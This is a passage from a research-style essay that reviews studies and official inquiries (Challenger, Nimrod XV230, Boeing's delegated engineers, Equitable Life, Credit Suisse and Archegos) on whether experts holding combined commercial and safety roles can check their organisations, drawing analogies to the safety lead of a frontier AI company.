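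Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, followed chief executives of English public hospitals as they moved between hospitals, to see whether good results followed them. They found little evidence that the choice of chief executive affected a wide range of measures, from staffing to patients' outcomes. If so, it can't matter much whether the chief executive is a doctor. English public hospitals give their chief executives less freedom than American private ones do, which may explain part of the difference from Goodall's result. But this study was designed to separate the chief executive's effect from the hospital's, which Goodall's could not do.

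### Kidney doctors and dialysis clinics

The hospital studies contain little evidence on doctors' financial interests. American dialysis clinics, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, are a better setting for studying these interests. Every clinic must have a medical director, normally a kidney doctor, who is responsible for the quality of care. The company that runs the clinic pays the director, who often refers patients there. Some directors also own a share of the clinic and so profit directly from its business.

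*Association Between Nephrologist Ownership of Dialysis Facilities and Clinical Outcomes* (Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the patients of nephrologists who owned dialysis facilities with the patients of those who did not. The owners' patients were somewhat more likely to have dialysis at home, which many patients prefer, and less likely to receive an expensive drug for anaemia. Other important outcomes, including deaths, did not clearly differ. However, doctors choose which clinics to invest in, and they may choose those with healthier patients or better staff.

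The company itself seems to have a larger effect. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason et al., 2020) examined more than 1,200 purchases of independent dialysis clinics by large chains. After a purchase, clinics gave higher doses of drugs that paid well, replaced nurses with less skilled technicians, and put fewer patients on the kidney transplant waiting list. More patients went into hospital, and more died. The study followed the same clinics, and often the same patients, before and after the sale, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the hospital comparisons.

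The clinics had to have a medical director before and after the sale. Eliason and colleagues did not study what the directors did, and some may have objected or left. But having a doctor formally responsible for care was evidently not enough to stop the owners from making it worse. An AI company's safety lead could be in a similar position if a new investor decided the company should release models twice as often.

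### Lawyers as executives

A company's chief lawyer, usually called the general counsel, is expected to stop colleagues from breaking the law. The general counsel often helps plan takeovers and other deals as well, so the role may be very similar to that of a safety lead with executive and commercial authority.

Morse, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Executive Lawyers*, compared American companies that hired a lawyer into the top executive team with companies that did not. At the companies that hired one, breaches of legal and regulatory rules fell by about half, and failures of internal monitoring fell by about a third. These results suggest that a seat among the executives can help an expert stop misconduct.

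The study also examined how the companies paid these lawyers. Lawyers whose contracts relied heavily on shares and options, which reward a rising share price, did less to prevent breaches. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, because a takeover can raise the share price, while nobody notices a lawsuit that was prevented.

Companies choose both the lawyer and the contract, so one that wants a dealmaker will offer shares and hire someone who likes making deals. That person might have been a weak gatekeeper even on a flat salary. The hiring result has a similar weakness, because a company that has just had a scandal may hire a lawyer and clean up its other procedures at the same time. The researchers could also count only breaches that came to light, so a low count may mean that a lawyer prevented breaches or made them harder to find.

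Pay can also affect how close to the legal limit a company goes. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) found more aggressive accounting at companies with very highly paid general counsel, although these lawyers seemed to keep the companies from breaking accounting rules. Pernell describes much the same behaviour among risk officers. In both cases, the company uses the expert's knowledge of exactly where the limit is to get closer to it.

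Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, come closest to measuring the effect of sign-off, though their study is narrower. They examined companies' written policies on when executives may trade their own company's shares. Many policies banned trading during certain periods, but executives often traded then anyway. Their profits were substantially lower only where the general counsel had to approve each trade beforehand. Companies with that rule may also be stricter in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the general counsel's power is clearly defined and limited to one kind of decision, and an executive who ignores it leaves a record.

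### Rank, reporting line and pay

The three occupations can be compared on the features of a post that a company can most easily change.

| | Risk officers in banks | Doctors in hospitals and clinics | Lawyers in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Lower risk where rank and pay are part of strong risk management; no clear benefit from a post required by law | Better quality ratings under doctors, but little sign that individual chief executives matter in England | About half as many rule breaches after a lawyer joins the top executives |
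| Reporting line | Much better crisis returns when reporting to the board, based on 13 banks | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |
| Pay | Higher relative pay goes with fewer mortgage defaults at lenders; weak link with bank risk | Mixed results for doctors who own part of a clinic | Less gatekeeping when pay depends heavily on shares |

The results on pay seem to conflict, since high pay looks like a good sign in the mortgage study and a bad one in the studies of lawyers. This is partly because pay both shows colleagues how important somebody is and gives that person something to lose. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out of the risk officer's pay when they built their index, so it mostly measures importance, while Morse and her colleagues looked at the shares and options themselves. A company could therefore pay its safety lead as much as the head of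 sales, to show that she matters, without tying any of it to the share price or the launch date. Nobody has tested that combination directly, and a flat salary of $2 million a year could still make her more agreeable by making her afraid of losing her job.

Rank is more promising, but a lawyer who joins the top executives usually also hears about deals earlier, meets the board more often and earns more. The studies cannot show which of these prevents breaches. Knowing this would be useful because a safety lead can have early information and regular access to directors without being responsible for the launch date.

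None of these researchers could observe the decisions, so they did not know how often a risk officer objected to a trade, or whether a newly promoted lawyer approved deals that he would once have opposed. Data on losses and breaches also cover only what went wrong in the years studied, and a company can take a terrible risk for years without harm. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, they reorganise often, and the accidents people fear most have not happened, so nobody can yet study their safety leads statistically, as Ellul and Yerramilli studied risk officers. For now, the missing evidence has to come from records of individual cases, where investigators could read the memos and question the people who signed them.

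## Inquiries into engineering accidents

Three official inquiries examined accidents involving a space shuttle, a military aircraft and an airliner. In each case, it matters whether the expert had the authority to call a halt, whether they used it, and whether anyone else in the same post would have done better.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol made for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. Within a month, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) was questioning Thiokol's engineers and managers under oath.

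On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted a very cold night, and Thiokol expected the rings to be at about 29 degrees Fahrenheit by launch time. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, said that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at about 53 degrees. When Boisjoly inspected those boosters afterwards, he found coal-black grease between the rings of two joints, which meant that gas had got past the first ring.

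Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked the engineers in Utah to recommend a minimum temperature. He also asked them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

At about 8:45 pm, Thiokol and NASA began a telephone conference. The engineers went through their charts, and Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then asked for the recommendation of Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme. At this point Kilminster deferred to the engineers, saying he could not recommend a launch against their advice.

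Mulloy did not think the engineers had shown that cold caused gas to get past the rings, because it had also happened on a launch at 75 degrees. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April, a remark he later said people had quoted out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

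Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss the matter privately and took about thirty. According to the Presidential Commission's report, about ten engineers were in the room with four managers: Lund, Kilminster, Calvin Wiggins and Jerry Mason, the most senior. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket cases, sketched the joint for the managers on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they felt they were not getting through. Mason said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then polled only the managers, who agreed to launch.

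At about 11 pm, Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Kilminster could name only one piece of evidence that Thiokol had not already discussed with NASA that evening: tests suggesting that a ring could lose three times as much material as one had in January 1985 and still seal. The managers also reasoned that if the first ring let gas through, the second would stop it. But NASA had officially classed the joint as having no backup since December 1982.

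### What the hat changed

Mason told the Presidential Commission that by the remark he had meant someone had to use judgment, because nobody could calculate how much the cold would slow the ring. That calculation was indeed impossible, but Boisjoly and Thompson had just given their judgment as engineers. The chairman, William Rogers, asked whether the remark had pressured a subordinate to change his mind. Mason said he hoped not, but that "it could be interpreted that way".

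Lund gave a different explanation. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, but could not. He realised only several days later that they had reversed their usual position. Boisjoly and another engineer, Brian Russell, also described this reversal. Kilminster said he had not felt he had to prove the launch unsafe.

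When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether NASA launches. It waits if the engineers must show that the seals will hold, but launches if they must show that the seals will fail. Lund could therefore have moved from no to yes without changing his estimate of the danger or knowingly going against it. That would involve neither dishonesty nor biased beliefs, which are mostly what the experiments on assigned roles looked for. The safety lead at the AI company would face the same change if the chief executive stopped asking her whether the model was safe and instead asked her to prove that two odd results were more than noise.

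NASA raised its objections before Mason made his remark, so the burden of proof had probably shifted before Lund switched from an engineer's role to a manager's. The Presidential Commission also put much of the blame on NASA, the customer. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund had the power to stop the launch, though he may not have known it. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, and Mason testified that he understood he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision. Lund said he had not known whether NASA would accept a recommendation against launching, since it had not accepted Thiokol's first one. He therefore faced role ambiguity as well as role conflict, and a written rule making a contractor's recommendation against launching final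 would have removed the ambiguity.

If Boisjoly or Thompson had held Lund's post, Thiokol would very probably have stuck to its original advice against launching. But a person's duties did not reliably predict which side he took that night. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that he was responsible for the boosters' cost and schedule as well as their technical performance, yet he kept arguing for a delay after his company had given in. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Hardy had a technical post, as deputy head of science and engineering at Marshall, but he thought the engineers' case was weak.

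### Years of accepted damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks that accounts of the Challenger accident make too much of the evening before the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that NASA and Thiokol had spent years getting used to a joint that did not behave as its designers had predicted. Each time the engineers found damage, they studied it, explained it and judged it acceptable, and the next flight came back safely. She calls this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers demanded solid data, as their organisation always did, and the engineers could not show why this flight was different from earlier ones they had accepted. She argues that the managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule.

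Much of the Presidential Commission's own evidence fits this reading. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project did not class ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to more senior managers. Even Boisjoly's main chart that evening came from an earlier presentation in Washington, where it had set out both the danger and the reasons for continuing to fly.

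However, not everyone had got used to the damage. In August 1985, Thompson wrote a memo recommending that flights stop until Thiokol could squeeze the rings about twice as tightly. He never received a formal reply. A slow drift over several years also doesn't explain why the same four managers who opposed the launch at ten o'clock supported it an hour later.

Vaughan's account better explains why a warning needed such strong proof, while Lund's testimony better explains how he gave way. The two explanations lead to different remedies. A more stubborn vice president would probably have saved Challenger, but the shuttle would have kept flying with the same joint, which might have failed on another cold morning. A safety officer with no commercial duties could also have got used to the damage, because each safe return looked like evidence that it did not matter. NASA's later decision to give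 engineers a separate line of technical authority addresses the problem Lund described more directly than the one Vaughan did.

### The Nimrod project leader

Unlike Lund, who had to decide in one evening, Group Captain George Baber of the Royal Air Force (RAF) had years to decide, but nobody ever presented the danger to him as a single question.

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

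Baber had led the Ministry of Defence team that supported the Nimrod fleet. He held delegated airworthiness authority, so his superiors had formally made him responsible for the aircraft's safety, and he also answered for cost and delivery. His best chance to find the danger was the safety case, a document setting out the evidence that an aircraft is safe enough to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for his team, and another company, QinetiQ, gave independent advice.

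The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), harshly criticised the safety case. According to The Independent, it found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how much hazard remained, and had made only vague recommendations for further work. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* also criticised Baber's team for leaving a fairly junior person to manage the task without proper supervision.

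Baber had a lot else to do. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry, describes how his part of it, the Defence Logistics Organisation, had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. It went through repeated reorganisations while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for flights. Because a replacement was delayed, a fleet about 30 years old also had to keep flying for longer than planned. A former senior officer told the inquiry that in the late 1990s an ambitious officer had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

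This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The ministry could measure savings every year, but it could not easily tell a thorough safety case from a poor one. Baber had an incentive to pursue savings even without a bonus, because officers knew which achievements would help their careers. By the Review's account, he gave the safety case too little attention to realise that he had to weigh the fire risk against the budget.

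Baber told the inquiry that his superiors had sometimes failed to supervise him, and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the layer of senior officers above him in the chain of airworthiness responsibility. Another RAF officer said that team leaders like him had too little help in understanding their responsibilities. Haddon-Cave thought the pressures partly explained but did not excuse the failures of Baber and his subordinate, Wing Commander Michael Eagles. He also criticised the two most senior officers who had run the logistics organisation, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Some critics of the Review, including the former ministry engineer David Hill, say that the ministry had been neglecting airworthiness since about 1990, in which case the inquiry blamed some of the wrong people.

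Baber's defence has some merit. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, and the team's concerns were dismissed at a ministry meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". No team leader could have reversed the cuts alone, but Baber could have refused to accept the safety case or told his superiors that he could not do both jobs properly.

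Someone with no budget to protect would have had more time for the safety case but might still have missed the problem, since specialists had already seen the safety case. BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer was one of three managers whom Haddon-Cave held primarily responsible for the company's failures, and QinetiQ's representatives were also "lulled into a false sense of security". Both companies were working for a paying customer, so neither was as independent as a separate control post should be. However, the dangerous design dated from modifications made decades earlier, when the RAF still had a Chief Engineer with much more authority over airworthiness, so a strong engineering post had also missed the hazard.

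The Review recommended a single regulator for all military airworthiness, and the government agreed in principle, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

### Boeing's delegated engineers

Some Boeing employees have much stronger formal protection than Lund or Baber had. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets them approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. While doing this work they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently, and Boeing must make sure that nothing interferes with them. But Boeing still pays them, and many also do ordinary engineering work for the company.

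This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that 39% of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that some authorised employees knew a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic, but had not told the FAA even though they could report to it directly.

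Congress then ordered a review by outside experts. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, examined how Boeing was working at the time of the review, not the crashes. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

In 2021 Boeing had already separated the management of its authorised staff, more than 1,000 people, from its design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed a neutral adviser whom these staff could consult about problems at work. The panel thought the new structure reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, particularly in decisions about salaries and temporary layoffs.

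Some authorised employees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Although the formal reporting line had changed, the same people could often still reward or punish an engineer. Some authorised engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual review of the engineer's work for the FAA.

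Executive pay gave managers little reason to welcome a safety objection. The panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022.

The panel's report also shows that trying to keep the two roles apart had made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with authorised colleagues, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. An engineer will learn about problems later if her colleagues avoid her for fear of influencing her. Hospital doctors may similarly stop confiding in a colleague who has joined management.

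Giving the decisions back to the FAA would not necessarily have solved the problem. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled both the authorised employee and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. FAA engineers do not have to fear Boeing's salary reviews, but their own managers may still want to settle a matter quickly. The FAA was also struggling to keep experienced staff.

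The panel's report gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years and again allowed the company to issue some final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

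In September 2025 the FAA also proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, more than a year after Boeing had reorganised the unit. Among other violations, the FAA said that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Going into 2026, procedures were better and supervision was closer, but Boeing still paid the people who approved its aircraft for the regulator.

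### Hindsight and the choice of failures

Anyone who reads about the Challenger conference already knows that Boisjoly was right. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome more likely than people who do not, and wrongly believe they would have expected it anyway. Members of inquiries and their witnesses have the same difficulty. When a member of the Presidential Commission asked Lund why he had not simply told NASA that the decision was Thiokol's, Lund replied, "As a quarterback on Monday morning, that is probably what I should have done".

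The evidence also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. On the night before the launch, much of the argument was about two flights, at 53 and 75 degrees, that had both let gas past a ring. Investigators later plotted every flight, including those with no damage. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. Nobody showed that comparison during the conference, though the figures existed. It would be fair to criticise Thiokol for not making it, but Lund made his decision without having seen it.

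Participants' memories also differ. Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz of NASA both took part in an earlier call that afternoon. Lovingood told the Presidential Commission that he had understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but Reinartz said he had not.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn whether combined posts are dangerous, because nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that goes well. Suppose inquiries into ten accidents find that managers had overruled an expert's warning in nine of them. If managers also overrule experts before nine out of ten successful launches, the finding is no evidence that overruling experts causes accidents. If Lund had held firm, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, the joint would probably have sealed, and few people outside Thiokol would have heard of him. The record also leaves out experts who delayed launches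 that would have been safe.

Testimony can sometimes allow a rough comparison with earlier launches. Mason described NASA's pressure that evening as within the normal range, which suggests that Thiokol had felt similar pressure before safe launches. But he could not recall another time when Thiokol had at first advised against a launch that NASA wanted, and Thompson could not immediately think of another time when managers had overruled the engineers. If they remembered correctly, the reversal was unusual.

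An inquiry's instructions also affect what it finds. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* reprints the terms of reference, in which the government asked Haddon-Cave to assess where responsibility lay. An inquiry with that task will look hard for people who failed, and may give less attention to those who did the same job under the same pressure without an accident. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the Review had no statutory powers, sat in the ministry's buildings and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, although he considers its conclusions clearly independent.

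The Boeing panel avoided some of these problems because it studied people at their ordinary work instead of reconstructing one fatal decision. But Congress ordered the review because of the crashes, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel reported examples of pressure on authorised engineers, but not how often those engineers gave in.

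## Inquiries into an insurer, a bank and a hospital

From 1991 to 1997, the chief executive of Equitable Life, a British insurer, was also the expert required by law to watch for danger. In contrast, Robert Lund's engineers told him directly that Challenger should not fly, and George Baber had an outside company to advise him on the Nimrod.

Equitable was a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It mainly sold with-profits pension policies. Customers paid in for many years, and Equitable invested the money and shared out the profits as bonuses. It could not take back a yearly bonus once it had declared it. It also paid a final bonus at retirement, which it did not guarantee.

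HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009) describes how the government supervised life insurers. Since 1973 the law had relied heavily on each insurer's appointed actuary, a specialist in long-term financial risks such as how long pensioners will live. Every year the appointed actuary investigated the company's finances and estimated what it owed its customers. The actuary's report normally went to the board, and the regulator received a summary with the company's returns. Equitable's returns ran to some 400 pages a year in the late 1990s, so a regulator with few staff had good reason to want an appointed actuary it could trust.

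Roy Ranson had been Equitable's appointed actuary since 1982. On 1 July 1991 he also became chief executive, and he held both posts until the end of July 1997.

### The guaranteed annuities

Most of Equitable's customers used their savings at retirement to buy an annuity, which is an income for life. Many of the policies it sold until June 1988 guaranteed a minimum annuity rate. The guarantee cost nothing while market rates were higher, but they dipped below it in late 1993 and stayed below it from 1995.

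In 1998 Christopher Headdon, who followed Ranson as appointed actuary, gave the directors an example to explain Equitable's response. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees* reproduces the example, in which a customer retires with £100,000, made up of £80,000 that Equitable has guaranteed and a final bonus of £20,000. The policy guarantees an annuity rate of 10%, and the market rate is 9%.

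The customer might expect 10% of £100,000, or £10,000 a year. Equitable instead cut the final bonus to £10,000 and paid 10% of the remaining £90,000. That came to £9,000 a year, exactly what the customer would have received at the market rate. The guarantee was therefore worth nothing unless the market rate fell below 8%, when 10% of the £80,000 left without any final bonus would pay more.

Equitable's managers thought this was fair, because otherwise customers without guarantees would have to pay for those who had them. A High Court judge agreed with them in 1999. But in July 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against Equitable in a test case involving a policyholder named Alan Hyman. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to what Equitable owed.

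That was less than 5% of Equitable's £32 billion fund, but the company had little in reserve because it had made a selling point of handing out most of its profits. It put itself up for sale, found no buyer, and stopped taking new customers on 8 December 2000. The following July it cut the value of its customers' policies.

### What the board did not know

The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate. He reported in March 2004, and Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, contains a long ministerial summary of his findings. He calculated that the fund had paid maturing policies £1.8 billion more than their fair share, so generous bonuses had already weakened the company before the guarantees damaged it.

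Penrose found that Ranson had not told the board about management's decisions between 1983 and 1993 to recover the cost of the guarantees from final bonuses, or about the risk to customers who had no guarantee. The directors had at best a limited understanding of the problem until the autumn of 1997, just after he left. According to Penrose, the outside directors relied so heavily on Ranson for actuarial information that they could hardly influence how he ran that side of the business.

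In most insurers, a director who doubted the chief executive's bonus plans could ask the appointed actuary whether the company could afford them. At Equitable, the same man held both posts, so a director could not get a separate opinion from the appointed actuary.

In late 1993 one junior actuary, Andrew Soundy, learned how Equitable was handling the fall in interest rates and went to see Ranson, who asked him to propose alternatives. On 29 November Soundy sent a memo suggesting that people might think the current approach underhand. He later proposed keeping the extra cost within the group of policies that carried guarantees. Headdon, who was then in charge of valuing the company's liabilities, disagreed. Soundy met him and Ranson but did not persuade them. An actuary who loses a technical argument with the chief executive can normally take it to the appointed actuary, but Ranson held both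 posts.

The double post does not explain the whole disaster, because the decisions that Ranson kept from the board began in 1983, eight years before he became chief executive. In 1998 Headdon described the bonus policy as the view Equitable had held consistently for 15 years. So becoming chief executive does not seem to have changed Ranson's judgment, but it did protect that judgment from challenge, because after 1991 neither a new chief executive nor a new actuary was likely to question it.

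Splitting the posts in 1997 did not restore an independent check either. In September 1998 the executives estimated the worst-case cost of the guarantees at £1.5 billion. Headdon, who was now the appointed actuary but not chief executive, told the directors he would probably set aside about £100 million. He also made clear that he expected actuarial staff to support the company's policy without question.

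Equitable then bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and valued it at £809 million in its 1998 returns. Headdon wrote a side letter recording that the contract would be cancelled if claims went above £100 million. Penrose thought the regulator would not have given the contract so much weight if it had known about the letter. A company that splits a combined post can easily end up with the former holder's closest colleague in the control post, and he may defend the old decisions as firmly as his predecessor did.

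Boards can also fail to challenge an actuary who holds only one post. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005), which the government ordered because of Penrose's findings, reported that many users of actuarial advice admitted they trusted it without scrutinising it or having anyone else review it. Directors who receive a frontier AI company's test results are probably in much the same position.

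Penrose left it to the courts and the profession to judge whether Ranson had broken his professional duties. The profession later expelled Ranson, making him only the third person expelled in 18 years, according to a Financial Times article reposted in *Media stories*, a collection by the policyholder campaign EMAG. The disciplinary panel found that he had given the board too little information. Collins, Dewing and Russell, in *Between Maxwell and Micawber*, warn that Penrose's account is partly a literary creation, with characters and a plot. Its dates and memos are harder to dispute than its portrait of Ranson.

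### The regulators who allowed it

Ann Abraham, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, investigates complaints against government bodies, so she examined Equitable's regulators and not Equitable itself. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) contains her ten findings of maladministration. One was that the regulators had let Ranson be both chief executive and appointed actuary for more than six years. The system relied on the appointed actuary to act as a whistle-blower, and Ranson could not be expected to report himself. As a result, Abraham found, the regulators relied too much on one person's information from 1991 to 1997 and failed in their duty to check Equitable's finances themselves.

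According to HM Treasury, regulators did not want one person in both posts because he might end up with too much control. They pressed Equitable to separate the posts, but when it refused, they approved the appointment anyway.

The government argued that the regulators had no legal power to do anything else. A 1989 law had barred a company's officers and employees from acting as its auditor, but Parliament had created no such bar for actuaries. Abraham thought the regulators should at least have considered the powers they did have, or watched Equitable more closely to make up for the missing check. The government replied that Equitable could have challenged extra scrutiny in court.

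On the question of scrutiny, Abraham's argument is stronger. The regulators may have been unable to remove Ranson from either post, but the government later accepted that their actuarial advisers had failed to resolve obvious questions in the returns for 1990 to 1993. Penrose, quoted in the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Injustice unremedied* (2009), had similarly said that the double post increased the regulators' responsibility to test the actuary's assumptions independently, but that "challenge was ineffective". Even so, Abraham's finding on the double post was the only one of her ten that the government rejected outright. Kay (2008), in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, was more favourable to the regulators and thought that they came out of the affair with credit in many respects.

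Abraham could not establish that the double post had caused policyholders any loss. That conclusion is sensible, because the bonus policy began before the double post and continued after it ended. The Equitable case is clear evidence that a double post can leave a board and a regulator with one source of information, but much weaker evidence that a separate actuary would have saved the company.

### Breached limits at Credit Suisse

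Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank, had many separate control posts but still lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021, when its client Archegos Capital Management defaulted. Archegos managed the family fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's board appointed a committee of four directors to investigate, and they hired a law firm, Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews in three months.

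Archegos bet on shares through contracts called swaps. In a typical swap, the bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to the client, who pays a fee and puts down a deposit. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower deposits, and Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5% on its new swaps. On $1 billion of shares, that is $75 million. If the shares fall by 20%, the client owes $200 million, and if the client cannot pay, the bank loses the $125 million that the deposit does not cover. Archegos had also bet very large sums on a few companies, so a fall in a few share prices could ruin it.

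Two groups of specialists at Credit Suisse were supposed to prevent the Archegos losses. Prime Services Risk belonged to the part of the bank that served hedge funds, and Credit Risk Management belonged to the separate risk department. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists several more units with similar duties. The lawyers who reviewed the losses found no fraud and, as Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse publishes independent review of Archegos losses* explains, did not think the bank lacked the necessary controls. Staff had identified the risks, which the lawyers called "conspicuous".

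Credit Suisse set a limit on Archegos's potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted in a bad market. In 2020 the exposure rose to more than ten times the limit. Archegos also exceeded the limit on a test that simulated a severe stock market crash. Staff switched it to a milder test, known in the bank as "Bad Week", which produced a smaller number for the same shares.

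A committee responsible for risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not do so again until March 2021. In the meantime the bank tried to persuade Archegos to accept deposits that would rise with its risk, but Archegos kept putting off the discussion. Days before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion in collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. Most of this was money the bank owed Archegos because its shares had gone up, but the bank could have demanded larger deposits at the same time.

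A limit only helps if somebody has to act when a client exceeds it. At Credit Suisse, a breach led to an email, a meeting or a new way of measuring, and the client kept trading. *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?* (Moharkan, 2021) quotes the investigating lawyers, who blamed supervisors in both the investment bank and the risk department. So the specialists who reported outside the business did no better at enforcing the limits than those who worked within it.

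Recruitment partly explains why the risk team inside the business had become so accommodating. The bank had put a man in charge of the team who had previously managed its relationship with Archegos. He knew the client well, which is the usual argument for promoting someone with commercial experience, but he had much less experience of controlling risk. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* identifies the business's fear of losing the client as the main lesson, along with a risk department that was not tough enough. Two executives jointly ran the business, and each thought the other was responsible for the part that dealt with Archegos.

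The fear of losing Archegos is hard to justify even on commercial grounds. The bank had earned less than $20 million from the client in 2020, so its eventual loss on Archegos equalled more than 250 years of that income. A salesman paid on this year's revenue might still want to keep such a client, but a risk manager is employed to notice that the trade makes no sense, and he is no longer useful once he makes keeping the client his own goal.

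The lawyers found evidence that individuals had raised concerns appropriately, but both the business and the risk function "failed to heed" the warning signs, as quoted in The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* (2021). *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the bank's chief financial officer, David Mathers, was also chief executive of the two subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades, and sat on the committee that oversaw the bank's risks. American rules required someone at the top of such subsidiaries to review a risk report every quarter. Nobody has established whether Mathers received those reports.

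The bank punished 23 people, dismissed nine of them and recovered about $70 million in pay. Its chief risk officer, Lara Warner, left within weeks of the default. The bank's own directors commissioned the investigation, so it is more reliable on what staff did with the limits than on how well the directors had supervised them.

Paul Moore's experience at another bank, Britain's HBOS, shows why risk staff might prefer to be accommodating. Moore was head of group regulatory risk and reported to the finance chief. He says he told the board that the bank was growing too fast. In evidence quoted by StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, he compared his job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". He maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, fired him for the warning in November 2004, according to The Herald's *HBOS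 whistleblower hits back Crosby claims*. BBC News reported that HBOS said it had made him redundant in a reorganisation and replaced him with an experienced banker who reported directly to the chief executive. The accountants KPMG reviewed the dismissal in 2005 and did not support Moore's version, though they were also the bank's auditors. HBOS needed a government rescue and a takeover by Lloyds TSB in 2008. Crosby resigned from the financial regulator's board the next year, when Moore's evidence became public.

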